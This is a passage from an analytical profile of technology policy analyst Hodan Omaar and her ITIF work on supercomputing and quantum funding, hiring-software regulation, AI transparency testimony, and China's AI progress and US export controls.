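# Hodan Omaar: policy career at ITIF's Center for Data Innovation

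## Education, early jobs and posts at the Center for Data Innovation

Hodan Omaar is a technology policy analyst who worked from 2020 to 2026 at the Center for Data Innovation, the data and artificial intelligence arm of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. She joined as a policy analyst, and ITIF's page *Hodan Omaar* now lists her as a former senior policy manager. At the center, she wrote about supercomputers, quantum computing, hiring software, China's AI industry and US states' AI safety laws.

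### Before and during her time at the Center

Omaar has an MA in economics and mathematics from the University of Edinburgh. *Hodan O*, a profile on The Org, a website of company organisation charts, lists the dates as 2012 to 2016. This fits the usual length of the degree, since an MA of this kind at the older Scottish universities is a four-year first degree.

In Berlin she worked on the economics of blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record, copied across many computers, that grows as users add entries, so anyone who runs one as a database has to work out what to charge for storing data. She developed a financial model for that kind of storage, according to the OECD's speaker page *Hodan Omaar*. ITIF's biography gives her job title as "crypto-economist", while other speaker pages list her as an "economist".

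Her London job, as a senior consultant on technology and risk management, was further from economics. She audited IT security and management controls at various firms, which means checking whether a company's safeguards, such as limits on who can log in to a system or change its software, exist and work as its managers believe they do.

Neither ITIF nor the Center names the employers, but a second profile on The Org, *Hodan Omaar*, lists Deloitte UK from September 2017 to March 2020 for the London work and the Interplanetary Database for the work on blockchain storage. It also lists an undated post as research manager at El-Karama and the Global Dignity Fund, on efforts to end violence against women in the Middle East and North Africa. The Org gives no source, and no better one has turned up. The dates are at least plausible, since her earliest traceable article in the Center's archive, on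 federal rules for exchanging health data between computer systems, is dated 5 May 2020, soon after the Deloitte job is said to have ended. If she went straight from Deloitte to the Center, the Berlin job probably came before September 2017.

Her job titles are easier to establish because speaker pages and official documents record them. She was a policy analyst in early 2021, when the OECD page described her field as American AI policy in healthcare, education and government. Her author page at BRINK, a business news site, gives the same title and adds high-performance and quantum computing to her field. A September 2023 Senate document lists her as a senior policy analyst, as do undated speaker pages at AcademyHealth, a health services research organisation, and the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. By August 2024 she was senior policy manager.

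The last publication on her ITIF page is dated 26 April 2026. In it, she criticised a draft Japanese code on AI and intellectual property for requiring disclosures she considered technically infeasible. By the end of July 2026, her author page at the Center for Data Innovation listed her as a former senior policy manager. Neither organisation gives a date or reason for her departure, and searches up to early December 2026 found no public record of her next post.

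### ITIF and its outlook

Robert D. Atkinson founded ITIF, a nonprofit that describes itself as nonpartisan, in 2006 and led it for two decades. Daniel Castro, who had joined in 2007, succeeded him as president on 4 May 2026 (ITIF, 2026). ITIF contains several smaller policy centres, on subjects such as clean energy, competition law and the life sciences. The Center for Data Innovation is its centre for data and AI. It has staff in Washington, London and Brussels, according to its *About the Center*.

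Castro founded the Center, and the Center for Data Innovation's page *Daniel Castro* still lists him as its director. He therefore ran the unit where Omaar spent her whole think-tank career, and he now also runs its parent organisation, ITIF. Like Omaar, he once audited IT security and management controls. He did so before ITIF, at the Government Accountability Office, the federal government's auditor, according to ITIF's page *Daniel Castro*.

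ITIF is unusually open about its assumptions. Its statement of principles calls innovation "almost always a force for good" and holds that economic and technology policy exists to raise income per head. ITIF says public policy "should almost always err on the side of spurring innovation". It accepts regulation that achieves a reasonable public goal with as little harm to innovation as possible and treats large and small firms alike. It also says digital businesses should give customers the same level of protection as older competitors do, though perhaps by different means.

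ITIF is not opposed to government in general. It rejects what it calls the romanticising of free markets, and it wants the state to pay for research and skills and to adopt new technology itself. The successes it claims include the regional innovation hubs in the CHIPS and Science Act, which is a large federal programme of technology spending, and a 2019 law on publishing government data that the Center had called for. ITIF usually says that such measures "reflected" or mirrored its proposals, which establishes agreement but leaves open who persuaded whom. An analyst with these principles can consistently ask Congress for both more public money and fewer rules.

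The principles set the burden of proof in advance. If policy should nearly always favour innovation, anyone proposing a new rule must show a harm, while opponents need only show a drawback. That seems a sensible default for products whose faults appear early and can be corrected. It is harder to defend for a technology whose worst failures might come without much warning, because the evidence needed to justify a rule may arrive only with the damage. ITIF has responded to this worry by disputing the size of the danger. In September 2026 Castro wrote that AI presents real risks, which warrant serious investment in security, testing and monitoring, but that claims of an imminent existential threat lack a clear empirical basis. He wanted safeguards that make AI systems more reliable and opposed slowing their development.

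### Who pays for it

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists about sixty donors that each gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Most are companies or trade associations. Five are foundations, including the Smith Richardson Foundation, and one is anonymous. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* (2020) records a two-year, $100,000 grant to ITIF for general operating costs, awarded in the autumn after Omaar arrived.

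Several of the corporate donors had a direct stake in what she wrote about. Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft develop AI models, and state safety laws for these models became one of her main subjects. The United States has restricted sales of NVIDIA's advanced chips to China since 2022. D-Wave makes quantum computers.

ITIF's donors disagree, however, over whether AI developers must pay for the songs and films they train models on. Universal Music, Disney and the Motion Picture Association are on one side and the AI developers are on the other, so any position ITIF takes would displease some donors. The donor list is more one-sided on safety regulation, since it includes many companies that would have to comply and no organisation whose main purpose is AI safety.

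ITIF does not disclose the amount or purpose of each gift, so readers cannot tell from its donor list what share of the budget comes from AI companies or whether any of their money paid for Omaar's work. ITIF says its internal code of ethics includes editorial independence. Omaar's arguments against rules for AI companies often matched the interests of firms that fund her employer, which is a reason to check those arguments carefully but is not evidence that they are wrong.

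### How an analyst there reaches policymakers

Publishing was the most visible part of Omaar's job. Her ITIF page lists twelve pieces between August 2025 and April 2026. In one, she recommended low-cost AI tools for street cleaning in Philadelphia after a rubbish crisis there. In another, she opposed the GRID Act, a bill on data centers and electricity prices, arguing that it would punish data centers for problems caused by how the electricity market works. She preferred to reward centers that can adjust their demand. In a third, she praised South Korea for putting AI strategy, promotion and regulation into a single law, but criticized the regulatory part as too blunt. These are short commentaries tied to a bill or an event, written while a decision is still open.

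In December 2025 the Center filed comments with the International Trade Administration, the federal agency that promotes American exports, on a new programme for selling American AI abroad. Anyone may file comments when an agency requests them, and the agency does not have to follow them.

Written testimony serves a similar purpose in a legislature. A person or organisation submits a statement for a committee's record, and the author does not have to appear. Omaar's best-documented example dates from 12 September 2023, when a Senate subcommittee on consumer protection held a hearing on transparency in AI. The Center published her statement as *Testimony on “The Need for Transparency in AI”* (2023), and ITIF filed the same text as *Comments to the Senate Subcommittee on Consumer Protection* (2023).

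Omaar's testimony was a written statement, printed in the appendix to the official record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It begins on page 68, between a letter from the R Street Institute and a statement from the Cato Institute, two other Washington think tanks. Four witnesses appeared in person: the chief executive of the software trade group BSA, a dean from Carnegie Mellon University, the director of the organisation WITNESS and a vice president of the Information Technology Industry Council. Senators questioned them at the hearing and sent them more questions in writing afterwards. The record lists no questions to Omaar. Every member of the subcommittee could read her argument, but none had to respond to it, and she had no occasion to defend it.

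Teaching gave Omaar more direct contact with congressional and federal staff. Her page lists the spring 2025 and spring 2026 courses of Tech Policy 202, an ITIF seminar series open only to them. Staff members draft bills and advise the legislators who vote on them, so a course that explains an emerging technology can influence how they see a problem before any particular bill exists. This teaching is also the hardest part of her work to assess from outside, because her page describes only the general subject of the course.

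She also took part in public events. A panel on Capitol Hill in December 2025 covered open-source AI models, which outsiders can download and adapt, and how Congress could support them. Another, in March 2026, covered ways of showing where a digital image or text came from. ITIF held it with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group that writes a technical standard for this purpose. Her page also lists 2025 discussions of AI agents, American AI partnerships with poorer countries, and the infrastructure that AI needs. She moderated the last of these at a commercial conference in June. In November 2025 she spoke about cooperation with Japan on AI governance and quantum technology.

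Omaar also briefed journalists twice for the National Press Foundation, which trains reporters. The first briefing, in March 2025, covered China's progress in AI, and its title described the country's leap as no surprise to anyone who knew where to look. The second, in February 2026, covered AI and licensing, specifically the court cases and contracts that decide whether AI developers pay for the content they use.

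### The Senate briefing on quantum technology

On 25 March 2025 Omaar briefed staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on quantum cooperation with South Korea. The National Bureau of Asian Research, an independent research institute, convened the briefing, which was not a hearing, with support from the Korea Foundation, South Korea's public-diplomacy agency. The photograph captions in ITIF's *U.S.-ROK Cooperation and Leadership in Batteries and Quantum Technologies* (2025) list the audience as the committee itself, but the event description identifies it as the committee's staff.

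That month, the same institute published Cha and Strub's *U.S.-ROK Tech Cooperation* (2025), again with the Korea Foundation's support. The report contains a chapter by Omaar on the American quantum industry and a set of policy options that she wrote with the South Korean contributor Jae Young Kwon. Her chapter divides the field into three markets. Quantum computing, which uses the behaviour of very small particles to perform certain calculations, is projected to make up 87 percent of the total market by 2040, but it is the least mature. Quantum communication (7 percent), which protects data in transit, and quantum sensing (6 percent), which allows very precise measurement for uses such as navigation, are much closer to practical use.

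Omaar argues that the United States has put most of its effort into computing and neglected smaller markets that are nearly ready, while China has done the opposite and taken the lead in secure quantum communication. She adds that American public funding comes from many departments with no central direction, so projects sometimes run in parallel. She wants a more balanced strategy and deeper joint research with allies, including South Korea.

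The chapter also reports that private investment in American quantum technology fell 54 percent, from $2.4 billion in 2021 to $1.1 billion in 2024. But the article she cites for this appeared in June 2024, so it cannot have contained a final total for that year. Investment may well have fallen by about that much, but the dates need checking before anyone relies on the figure.

Kwon's chapter in the report complicates Omaar's main point. He agrees that China has probably overtaken the United States in quantum communication, but attributes this largely to a deliberate American choice. Washington prioritized post-quantum cryptography, new encryption methods that run on ordinary computers and should withstand attack by quantum ones, over networks that send encryption keys by quantum signals. If Kwon is right, part of the gap that Omaar attributes to neglect came from choosing a different way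 to keep messages secret. A Senate staff member would want to know whether that choice was a mistake before paying to reverse it.

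## Supercomputing, quantum computing, hiring software and AI transparency, 2020 to 2023

From her first year at the Center, Omaar asked Congress for more computing funding, and she called for more government spending in her early reports on supercomputers and quantum technology. In her work on hiring software and AI transparency, she mostly argued for less regulation.

### Computing time for researchers

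Academic scientists who need more computing power than their university has can apply for time on a national supercomputer. Two agencies fund most of these machines. The Department of Energy runs the largest, which serve a small number of demanding projects, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) supports mid-sized systems for the many researchers with smaller needs. In *How the United States Can Increase Access to Supercomputing*, Omaar (2020) showed that funding had shifted towards the largest machines. Between 2010 and 2019, the Department of Energy's inflation-adjusted spending rose by about 90 percent to $523 million, while NSF's fell by about half to $167 million.

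In 2019, NSF's budget covered less than a third of the computing time that researchers requested through XSEDE, its programme for sharing supercomputers. Applicants to the Department of Energy's main programme also requested more than three times the computing time it planned to award in 2020. Omaar therefore asked Congress for $10 billion over five years, including at least $500 million a year for NSF and $1.5 billion a year for the Department of Energy.

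Those sums are roughly triple the 2019 budgets, which is a crude way to estimate the cost of ending the shortage. Requesting computer time takes little effort, and applicants who expect a cut have a reason to ask for extra. Omaar answers that most XSEDE applicants already hold peer-reviewed grants, so the shortage delays work that reviewers have judged worth funding. That is a good reason to believe the shortage exists, but it does not establish its size. The calculation also fails to adjust for inflation. The $167 million is in 2010 dollars, equal to about $195 million in 2019 dollars, so tripling it would cost more than $500 million. However, computing gets cheaper every year. The $10 billion is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

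Omaar wanted NSF to favour states whose universities do a lot of AI research with little computing power, and named Alabama, Indiana, Utah and Georgia. She measured each state's access to supercomputers by how much XSEDE time its researchers used. This measure is unreliable, because low use can also reflect low interest or a good supercomputer at the researchers' own university. She mentions in the report that Indiana University and Georgia Tech had both just acquired new supercomputers.

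In one of her eleven recommendations, she backed a bill for a task force to plan a shared national computing resource for AI research. Congress soon created the task force in the defence act that became law in January 2021. The bill predated her report, so her recommendation is better evidence that she agreed with the plan than that she influenced it. Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), a university blueprint for the resource, lists her among many people from companies, think tanks, universities and Congress. NSF opened a pilot version of the resource in January 2024.

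In *NSF for the Future Act Will Increase U.S. Access to Supercomputing* (2021), Omaar welcomed the bill, which she thought met part of the need. Much of it went into the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Such an act only sets spending targets, and a separate budget law has to supply the money. According to Omaar's later account, the 2023 budget fell nearly $3 billion short of the act's targets for NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy's science office.

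### The American quantum programme

*The U.S. Approach to Quantum Policy* (Omaar, 2023) also describes a gap between targets and budgets. It focuses on the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, which authorised just over $1.2 billion over five years and created a coordinating office and an expert advisory committee. Federal spending on quantum research roughly doubled under the act, from $449 million in 2019 to $918 million in 2022. The programmes expired on 30 September 2023, ten days before the report came out.

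Omaar found that the research centres were doing fairly well. NSF had funded five institutes at universities, and the Department of Energy had funded five centres at its laboratories, to get physicists, engineers and computer scientists working together. The advisory committee thought this was going well, apart from the paperwork. Omaar was more concerned about equipment. American facilities were technically excellent, but far more researchers wanted to use them than they could take, and access was easier in Europe.

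Her central request was for Congress to renew the act with at least $525 million a year until 2028, or about $2.6 billion in all, on top of the CHIPS and Science money. She also wanted:

- full funding for QUEST, a $165.8 million programme that would give researchers access to quantum computers, including private ones
- at least $300 million over five years for equipment and materials
- $32 million for quantum teaching in schools
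- a regular study of what workers the industry needs
- a review of the supply chain, where China does 85 percent of the world's rare-earth processing
- joint projects with allies, with the resulting discoveries shared in proportion to what each country pays.

Omaar admits that it is hard to say how much funding is enough, because there are few consistent measures of what the first five years achieved. She does not explain how she arrived at $525 million, and a coalition of scientific organisations had asked for $675 million. She compares American spending with that of rivals, including China, whose public funding for quantum computing is almost eight times the American level, but the comparison does not cover what they achieved with the money.

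The case for government as an early customer is stronger. Omaar points to Britain, which put about £174 million into industry-led quantum projects and attracted £390 million from companies. Early sales would give firms revenue to reinvest while larger machines are still years away. The Progressive Policy Institute (2024) likewise distinguishes quantum annealing, which companies already use for optimisation problems such as scheduling, from more general machines, whose uses are mostly further off. Buying early would first help makers of annealing machines, including D-Wave, which is on ITIF's current donor list.

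A year after the programmes lapsed, Congress was still working to renew them, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. Omaar spoke to Senate staff again in March 2025 and made much the same complaint about coordination.

### Software that screens job applicants

In *Principles to Promote Responsible Use of AI for Workforce Decisions* (2021), Omaar turned from spending to regulation. Employers were buying AI tools to recruit, assess and pay people, and critics worried about bias and intrusive monitoring. Some wanted government to restrict the tools until they were proved safe. Omaar argued that this would do more harm than good by raising the cost of developing AI and blocking useful applications along with bad ones.

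Four of her eight principles encourage use of the tools. Government should adopt them early and share what it learns, data protection law should allow for them, employee data should move freely between countries, and regulators should not restrict the data that goes into the systems. The other four set limits. Discrimination law should apply whether or not an employer uses AI. New privacy rules should require consent for the more invasive uses of biometric data, such as face or voice recordings. Regulation should be national, and it should apply to employers instead of the companies that sell the software.

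The last of these is the most contestable, and a résumé-screening tool is a good test of it. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks applicants and favours some names over others. This fault is realistic. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes tests in which language models favoured résumés with white-associated names in 85.1 percent of comparisons and those with Black-associated names in 8.6 percent.

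Under Omaar's principles, regulators would not tell the vendor what to train the software on. A rejected applicant would bring a claim against the employer, just as if a recruiter had rejected the application, and the employer could not escape liability by pointing to the software. Her reason, as summarised in Workplace Insight's *Policymakers should encourage the responsible use of AI in decision-making*, is that employers make the most important decisions about how a system affects workers. An advantage of this rule is that employers who are liable for a biased tool have a strong reason to test it before buying and to demand guarantees from the seller.

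Discrimination is hard to prove because cases depend heavily on what the employer knew and did. OnLabor, a labour law blog, argues that applicants can rarely show that an employer is liable for a biased algorithm without records of how it was chosen and tested. The vendor may hold many of those records and may be the only party able to see a pattern across employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a history of mental illness, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and every one of them rejected him. Each employer could see only its own rejection. He sued Workday, and the court let his claims proceed under laws on race, age and disability, according to *Algorithmic Managers*, an article from the Virginia Journal of Law and Technology. The ruling did not find Workday liable, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that applies only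 to employers.

Newer tools make her principle harder to sustain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (2026) describes systems that hold conversational interviews with candidates and carry out several steps of recruitment with little human involvement. As software handles more of the process, it becomes less obvious that the employer makes the important decisions.

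American law has followed Omaar in part. Illinois now treats it as a civil rights violation when an employer's AI system discriminates against protected groups, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. That matches her views on discrimination law and on employers, though she wanted national rules rather than state ones. New York City went further and required employers to publish yearly bias audits. The results would not have surprised her. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The city's law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software, so a missing report does not prove a breach. The finding mainly discredits an audit rule that lets companies opt out, so it supports critics of audits less than it appears to.

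### The 2023 Senate testimony

Omaar left hiring out of her written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2023 because the subcommittee dealt with consumer protection. Her four points apply the same outlook to AI in general.

The first concerns NIST, the federal institute that writes voluntary technical standards. In January 2023 it had published a framework to help companies identify, measure and manage the ways their AI systems could cause harm. Omaar wanted companies to use it but doubted that standards could settle every question. She imagined two shopping sites, one that recommends products by taste alone and one that also considers price. Both work without error, yet they will treat richer and poorer customers differently, and no technical test can determine which is fairer.

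She proposes instead that regulators hold operators accountable after an algorithm causes harm. Regulators would ask whether the operator can show that it took care, and would punish intent and negligence more severely than honest mistakes. This partly addresses the problem of proof in hiring cases, since a company that must show care has a reason to keep records, but it does less about harms that nobody notices. She continued to support voluntary standards in 2024. That April, the Center for Data Innovation (2024) published her endorsement of the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill to create such standards and places to test AI. That Congress ended without passing the bill.

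#### Does transparency cost accuracy?

Second, she argues that making AI more transparent can make it less accurate, so Congress should fund research on the trade-off before it legislates. She quotes a 2020 paper led by a NIST researcher, which contrasts accurate neural networks that give no explanations with simpler rule-based systems that people can follow but that tend to make more mistakes.

Omaar calls the trade-off "well-documented", but then quotes a 2022 paper by Sofie Goethals and colleagues as saying that no systematic study of it exists. In the paper, that sentence introduces such a study. Goethals and colleagues compared models on 90 datasets and found a loss of accuracy in most of them, usually small and only occasionally very large. This supports Omaar's cautious wording, that *some* systems get worse, but weakens the case for waiting.

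Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had already called the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. A few simple rules based mainly on age and past offences predicted it about as well. The disagreement is partly about different kinds of data. Neural networks have a large advantage with images, where no single pixel means much, but a smaller one with tables of income, age or payment history, which many decisions about consumers rely on.

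Omaar's evidence also covers only one kind of transparency, explaining how a model reached a result. Telling people that a company used AI, or publishing its error rates, doesn't change the model and so doesn't reduce its accuracy. In *Making AI more explainable to protect the public*, a statement to senators two months later, Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings stressed that people need to understand when and how AI affects their chances of a mortgage, a job or a college place. Disclosures like these can meet some of that need.

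#### The same standard as people

Omaar's third point is that a risky decision is equally risky whether a person or an AI makes it. If fake reviews harm shoppers, the penalty should be the same whether someone writes them by hand or generates them with AI. She criticised the European Union's draft AI Act for demanding "error-free" data and more explanation than anyone expects of human minds. Her criticism of the data requirement was reasonable, and the final law requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

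The usual reply is that a biased program can repeat the same mistake at every company that buys it, whereas a prejudiced manager affects one office. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute made this point to TechNewsWorld when the hiring report came out in 2021, although he supported Omaar's light-touch approach and thought that biases in software are usually easier to correct once someone finds them.

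If ten employers each have an even chance of rejecting an applicant and decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is just under 0.1 percent. If the employers share a vendor, their decisions are no longer independent and this calculation no longer holds. Researchers tested this with tools in actual use by running the models of Pymetrics, a hiring software company, on 1,000 applicants. Fortune (2026) reported that an applicant would need at least 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The researchers also examined the largest earlier study of hiring outcomes, in which total rejections occurred about as often as independent decisions would predict, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*.

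The effect has limits, since no applicant in the experiment failed with every model, but it is still a harm that no single human recruiter could cause. This finding is compatible with Omaar's principle that discrimination means the same thing for people and machines. However, the principle does not imply that both need the same amount of checking, because inspecting one widely used program protects far more people than inspecting one manager.

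#### Labels and the origin of content

Finally, she opposed laws that only require AI systems to disclose that they are AI. She argued that many products are meant to sound human and that a label could defeat their purpose. She preferred provenance tools, which attach secure information to a file showing who made it, when and how, and she wanted Congress to fund NIST's work on them. These tools cover human work as well as AI output, so a news photographer can use them to show that a picture is genuine.

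However, file data is a poor substitute for a label in a live conversation, because it does not show someone using a customer service line whether they are talking to a person. Forgers will not include it, and many websites remove it when users upload a picture. The European law ended up requiring companies both to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark generated content in a form that other software can detect.

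## China's progress in AI and how the United States should compete, 2024 to 2026

In her August 2024 ITIF report, *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, Omaar turned from American computing to China's AI industry. The Smith Richardson Foundation funded it as part of a series on whether Chinese industries can innovate. Omaar concluded that China would probably catch up with the United States and that American efforts to hold it back were unlikely to work. She therefore argued that the US government should concentrate on improving the American AI industry.

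Omaar drew on case studies of two companies, interviews and a roundtable with experts on Chinese AI, and global data on research, patents, talent and infrastructure. Experts could stay anonymous, which probably made them franker but prevents readers from checking what interests they had. She warned that China now publishes much less about its industries than it once did.

### The evidence on both sides

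Her figures put China level or ahead on the volume of research, and the United States well ahead on money and finished models.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 1,944 | 9,500 |
| Investment in AI companies, 2014 to 2024 | about $86 billion | about $605 billion |
| Generative AI papers, as of 2023 | 12,450 | 12,030 |
| Notable machine learning models, 2023 | 15 | 61 |
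| Share of AI patents also filed abroad | 4% | 32% |

The last row is a rough measure of quality, because filing abroad costs money and inventors tend to do it for the inventions they value most. But Chinese firms that sell mainly at home also have less reason to file elsewhere, so the gap in quality may be smaller than these percentages suggest. The United States also does better on citations. Of the ten organisations with the most-cited generative AI research, five were American and one was Chinese.

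The strongest support for her forecast is the data on talent. China produced 29 percent of the world's top-tier AI researchers (the top fifth, judged by papers at a leading conference) in 2019 and 47 percent in 2022. Many of them had left China, but the share of top-tier researchers working there rose from 11 percent to 28 percent over the same period, so China was both training and keeping more of them.

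Omaar cites research finding that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That is five times as many firms as the table gives for the whole country. The two counts cover different years and use different definitions, since the second includes robotics and big data companies. Omaar warns that definitions vary, but a reader who compares the two funding totals would still wrongly conclude that the state had invested twice as much as all investors together.

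She chose Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, two start-ups with roots in Tsinghua University in Beijing, for her case studies. Zhipu's GLM language model combined two existing training methods, predicting hidden words from the text on both sides and predicting each word from those before it. GLM hides stretches of text and then fills them in word by word. Moonshot specialised in long documents. Its chatbot Kimi could take in 200,000 Chinese characters when it came out in October 2023, and the company claimed 2 million by the following March.

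Omaar uses these examples to argue that China does more than copy. They do show original engineering, but that work built on a design Google researchers published in 2017, and one of Moonshot's founders had trained at Carnegie Mellon and interned at Google and Meta. Two of the country's best start-ups are also weak evidence about the average Chinese AI firm.

### What a Chinese-language test can show

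To show that China was catching up with the United States, Omaar compared scores on SuperCLUE, a test of how well models handle Chinese, including reasoning, calculation and writing code. In April 2024 the best American model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, scored 79 and the best Chinese models scored 73. In June OpenAI's new GPT-4o scored 81 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 77, narrowing the gap from 6 points to 4. (Omaar calls the Alibaba model Qwen 1.5 in her text but lists it as Qwen2 in her table.)

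A change of 2 points is too small to mean much. Several older models appear in both rounds, and their scores changed by zero to 6 points even though their names, and presumably the models, were the same. The test had probably become harder. At the same pace, China would have caught up by October 2024, but two months of data are weak evidence of a trend.

Her table allows a better comparison, which she does not make. The April version of GPT-4 Turbo was tested in both April and June. In April it scored 77, four points above the best Chinese model. In June it scored 75, and four Chinese models scored higher. They were all given the same June test, so a change in difficulty cannot explain the new ranking. In two months, Chinese developers had overtaken a strong American model, while OpenAI had moved ahead with a newer one.

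Even that result is about performance in Chinese. It is good evidence that a business in Shanghai could buy a local model nearly as capable as the best American one, but weak evidence about scientific work in English or long programming tasks, especially since Chinese developers had every reason to concentrate on their own language.

### Her case against export controls

Omaar judged that American controls on chip sales to China, in force since October 2022, had achieved limited success and had encouraged China to build its own industry. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips through cloud services or buy them from resellers, and Huawei sold packages of its own chips and software to businesses that could do without the best hardware.

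Omaar's evidence was more mixed than her conclusion. Some of the experts she interviewed thought the controls were hurting Chinese developers in the short term, while others doubted they would hold China back. She also cited a study that found 17 of 20 Chinese language models had used NVIDIA chips. This shows that chips were still reaching China easily, but also that Chinese developers depended heavily on them. Evasion may be a reason to abandon a rule or to enforce it better, and Omaar did not say why she preferred the first interpretation.

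ITIF's press release went further, calling the controls "counterproductive" and quoting Omaar as saying that the United States "may soon find itself in the position of copying China". The South China Morning Post based the headline of its article, *US Chokehold on China’s AI Progress ‘Unlikely to Succeed’*, on her forecast about American efforts. The article disclosed that the newspaper is owned by Alibaba, whose models had done well in her comparison.

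Omaar made eight recommendations, four on developing AI and four on using it:

1. Double the tax credit for research and development, and let companies deduct certain costs in full in the first year.
2. Release federal research money as projects reach agreed goals, and keep some funds free for promising new work.
3. Avoid policies that weaken American firms, such as overly strict export controls and unwarranted antitrust cases.
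4. Write a national data strategy to increase the supply of training data.
5. Draw up a national plan for AI adoption in fields such as health and education.
6. Make the federal government a heavy user of AI.
7. Invest in broadband, cybersecurity and other digital infrastructure.
8. Give employers a tax credit for at least half of what they spend on AI training.

Only the third measure directly concerns how the United States should treat China, and it would help NVIDIA and several large technology companies on ITIF's current donor list. The others would make about as much sense if China were not a rival. Her data are a reason for Congress to act quickly, but they do not show that these measures would work.

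### The reply: chips still constrain China

Supporters of the controls answer that Omaar used the wrong measure, because the controls can be working even if a strong Chinese model appears every few months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that controls can slow a whole AI industry more easily than they can stop one training run. A company short of chips can still put most of them into a single excellent model, but it will then have fewer left for experiments or for serving millions of customers.

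The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei would produce about 5 percent of NVIDIA's total AI computing power in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about its factories. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly described limited access to advanced chips as their main constraint. These companies have some reason to complain about American rules, but admitting weakness can hurt their standing with customers and investors, so the admissions deserve weight.

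Export controls are only part of the reason Chinese firms have less computing power than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. This is consistent with the investment gap in Omaar's table, and it means Chinese firms would probably still have less computing power even if they could buy any chip.

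Feith agrees with Omaar about evasion, but he wants Congress to close the gaps. He cites an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, and he describes how Chinese companies rented American chips in foreign data centers. The government has also been inconsistent, so nobody has yet seen what strict, steadily enforced controls would do. It blocked NVIDIA's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and approved the stronger H200 in December. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, it did not close the overseas rental route until November 2026, more than two years after Omaar had pointed to cloud access as a weakness.

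Much therefore depends on her other claim, that controls push China to make its own chips. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without comparable American controls, so it needs no push. His examples show that pressure is unnecessary, but not whether it speeds up China's chipmaking.

Rhodium projects that under looser rules, the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and three times if it grows fast. Under strict enforcement, the figures are 17 times and five times. Strict enforcement therefore widens the American lead if it has no effect on Chinese chipmaking. But if it causes Chinese chipmaking to grow fast instead of slowly, the lead in 2030 is fivefold under both policies, and Omaar's objection is a serious one. Even then, the United States would have had a larger lead in the years before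 2030.

### How the forecast has fared

Five months after Omaar's report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that matched recent OpenAI models using far less money and hardware, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The release surprised technology firms that had not taken Chinese competitors seriously. Readers of the report had less reason to be surprised, because Omaar's June 2024 table showed DeepSeek tied for the third-highest score, though she mentioned the company only in passing.

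Her March 2025 briefing for journalists followed from this. It was a public webinar with other speakers. The National Press Foundation's *NPF China DeepSeek Webinar Transcript* (2025) gives its title, "From DeepSeek to BYD", as a question about whether China was pulling ahead in innovation. RELX, a data analytics company, sponsored the webinar.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, later examined Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. It found the model the most capable from China at its release, but still behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2025). In the spring of 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

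As with SuperCLUE, the size of the gap in that last evaluation depends on the test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only about two months behind. On three mathematics competitions, CAISI found it within 3 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI is not disinterested, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it had fixed its list of tests in advance.

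The gap in hacking ability was larger. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's next major model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The previous leader among openly downloadable models was GLM-5.2, from the model family Zhipu created. Both of Omaar's case-study companies had stayed near the front of Chinese AI, which suggests she chose them well.

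By November 2026 the American lead was six to nine months, according to the analyst Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. China had not caught up, but it had kept pace with very fast American progress, which a country shut out of the field could not have done. Omaar's forecast is hard to judge because she said "only a matter of time" without giving a date, so China could stay behind for years without proving her wrong.

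Federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also saw other explanations for China's progress, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap*. This kind of training, called distillation, uses a stronger model's answers to improve a weaker one. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese labs can do with their own talent, data and chips from what they gain through American models and hardware. A lead measured in months combines the two. Omaar was right that China does more than copy, but some of its recent progress may still depend on American work.

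### Selling American AI abroad

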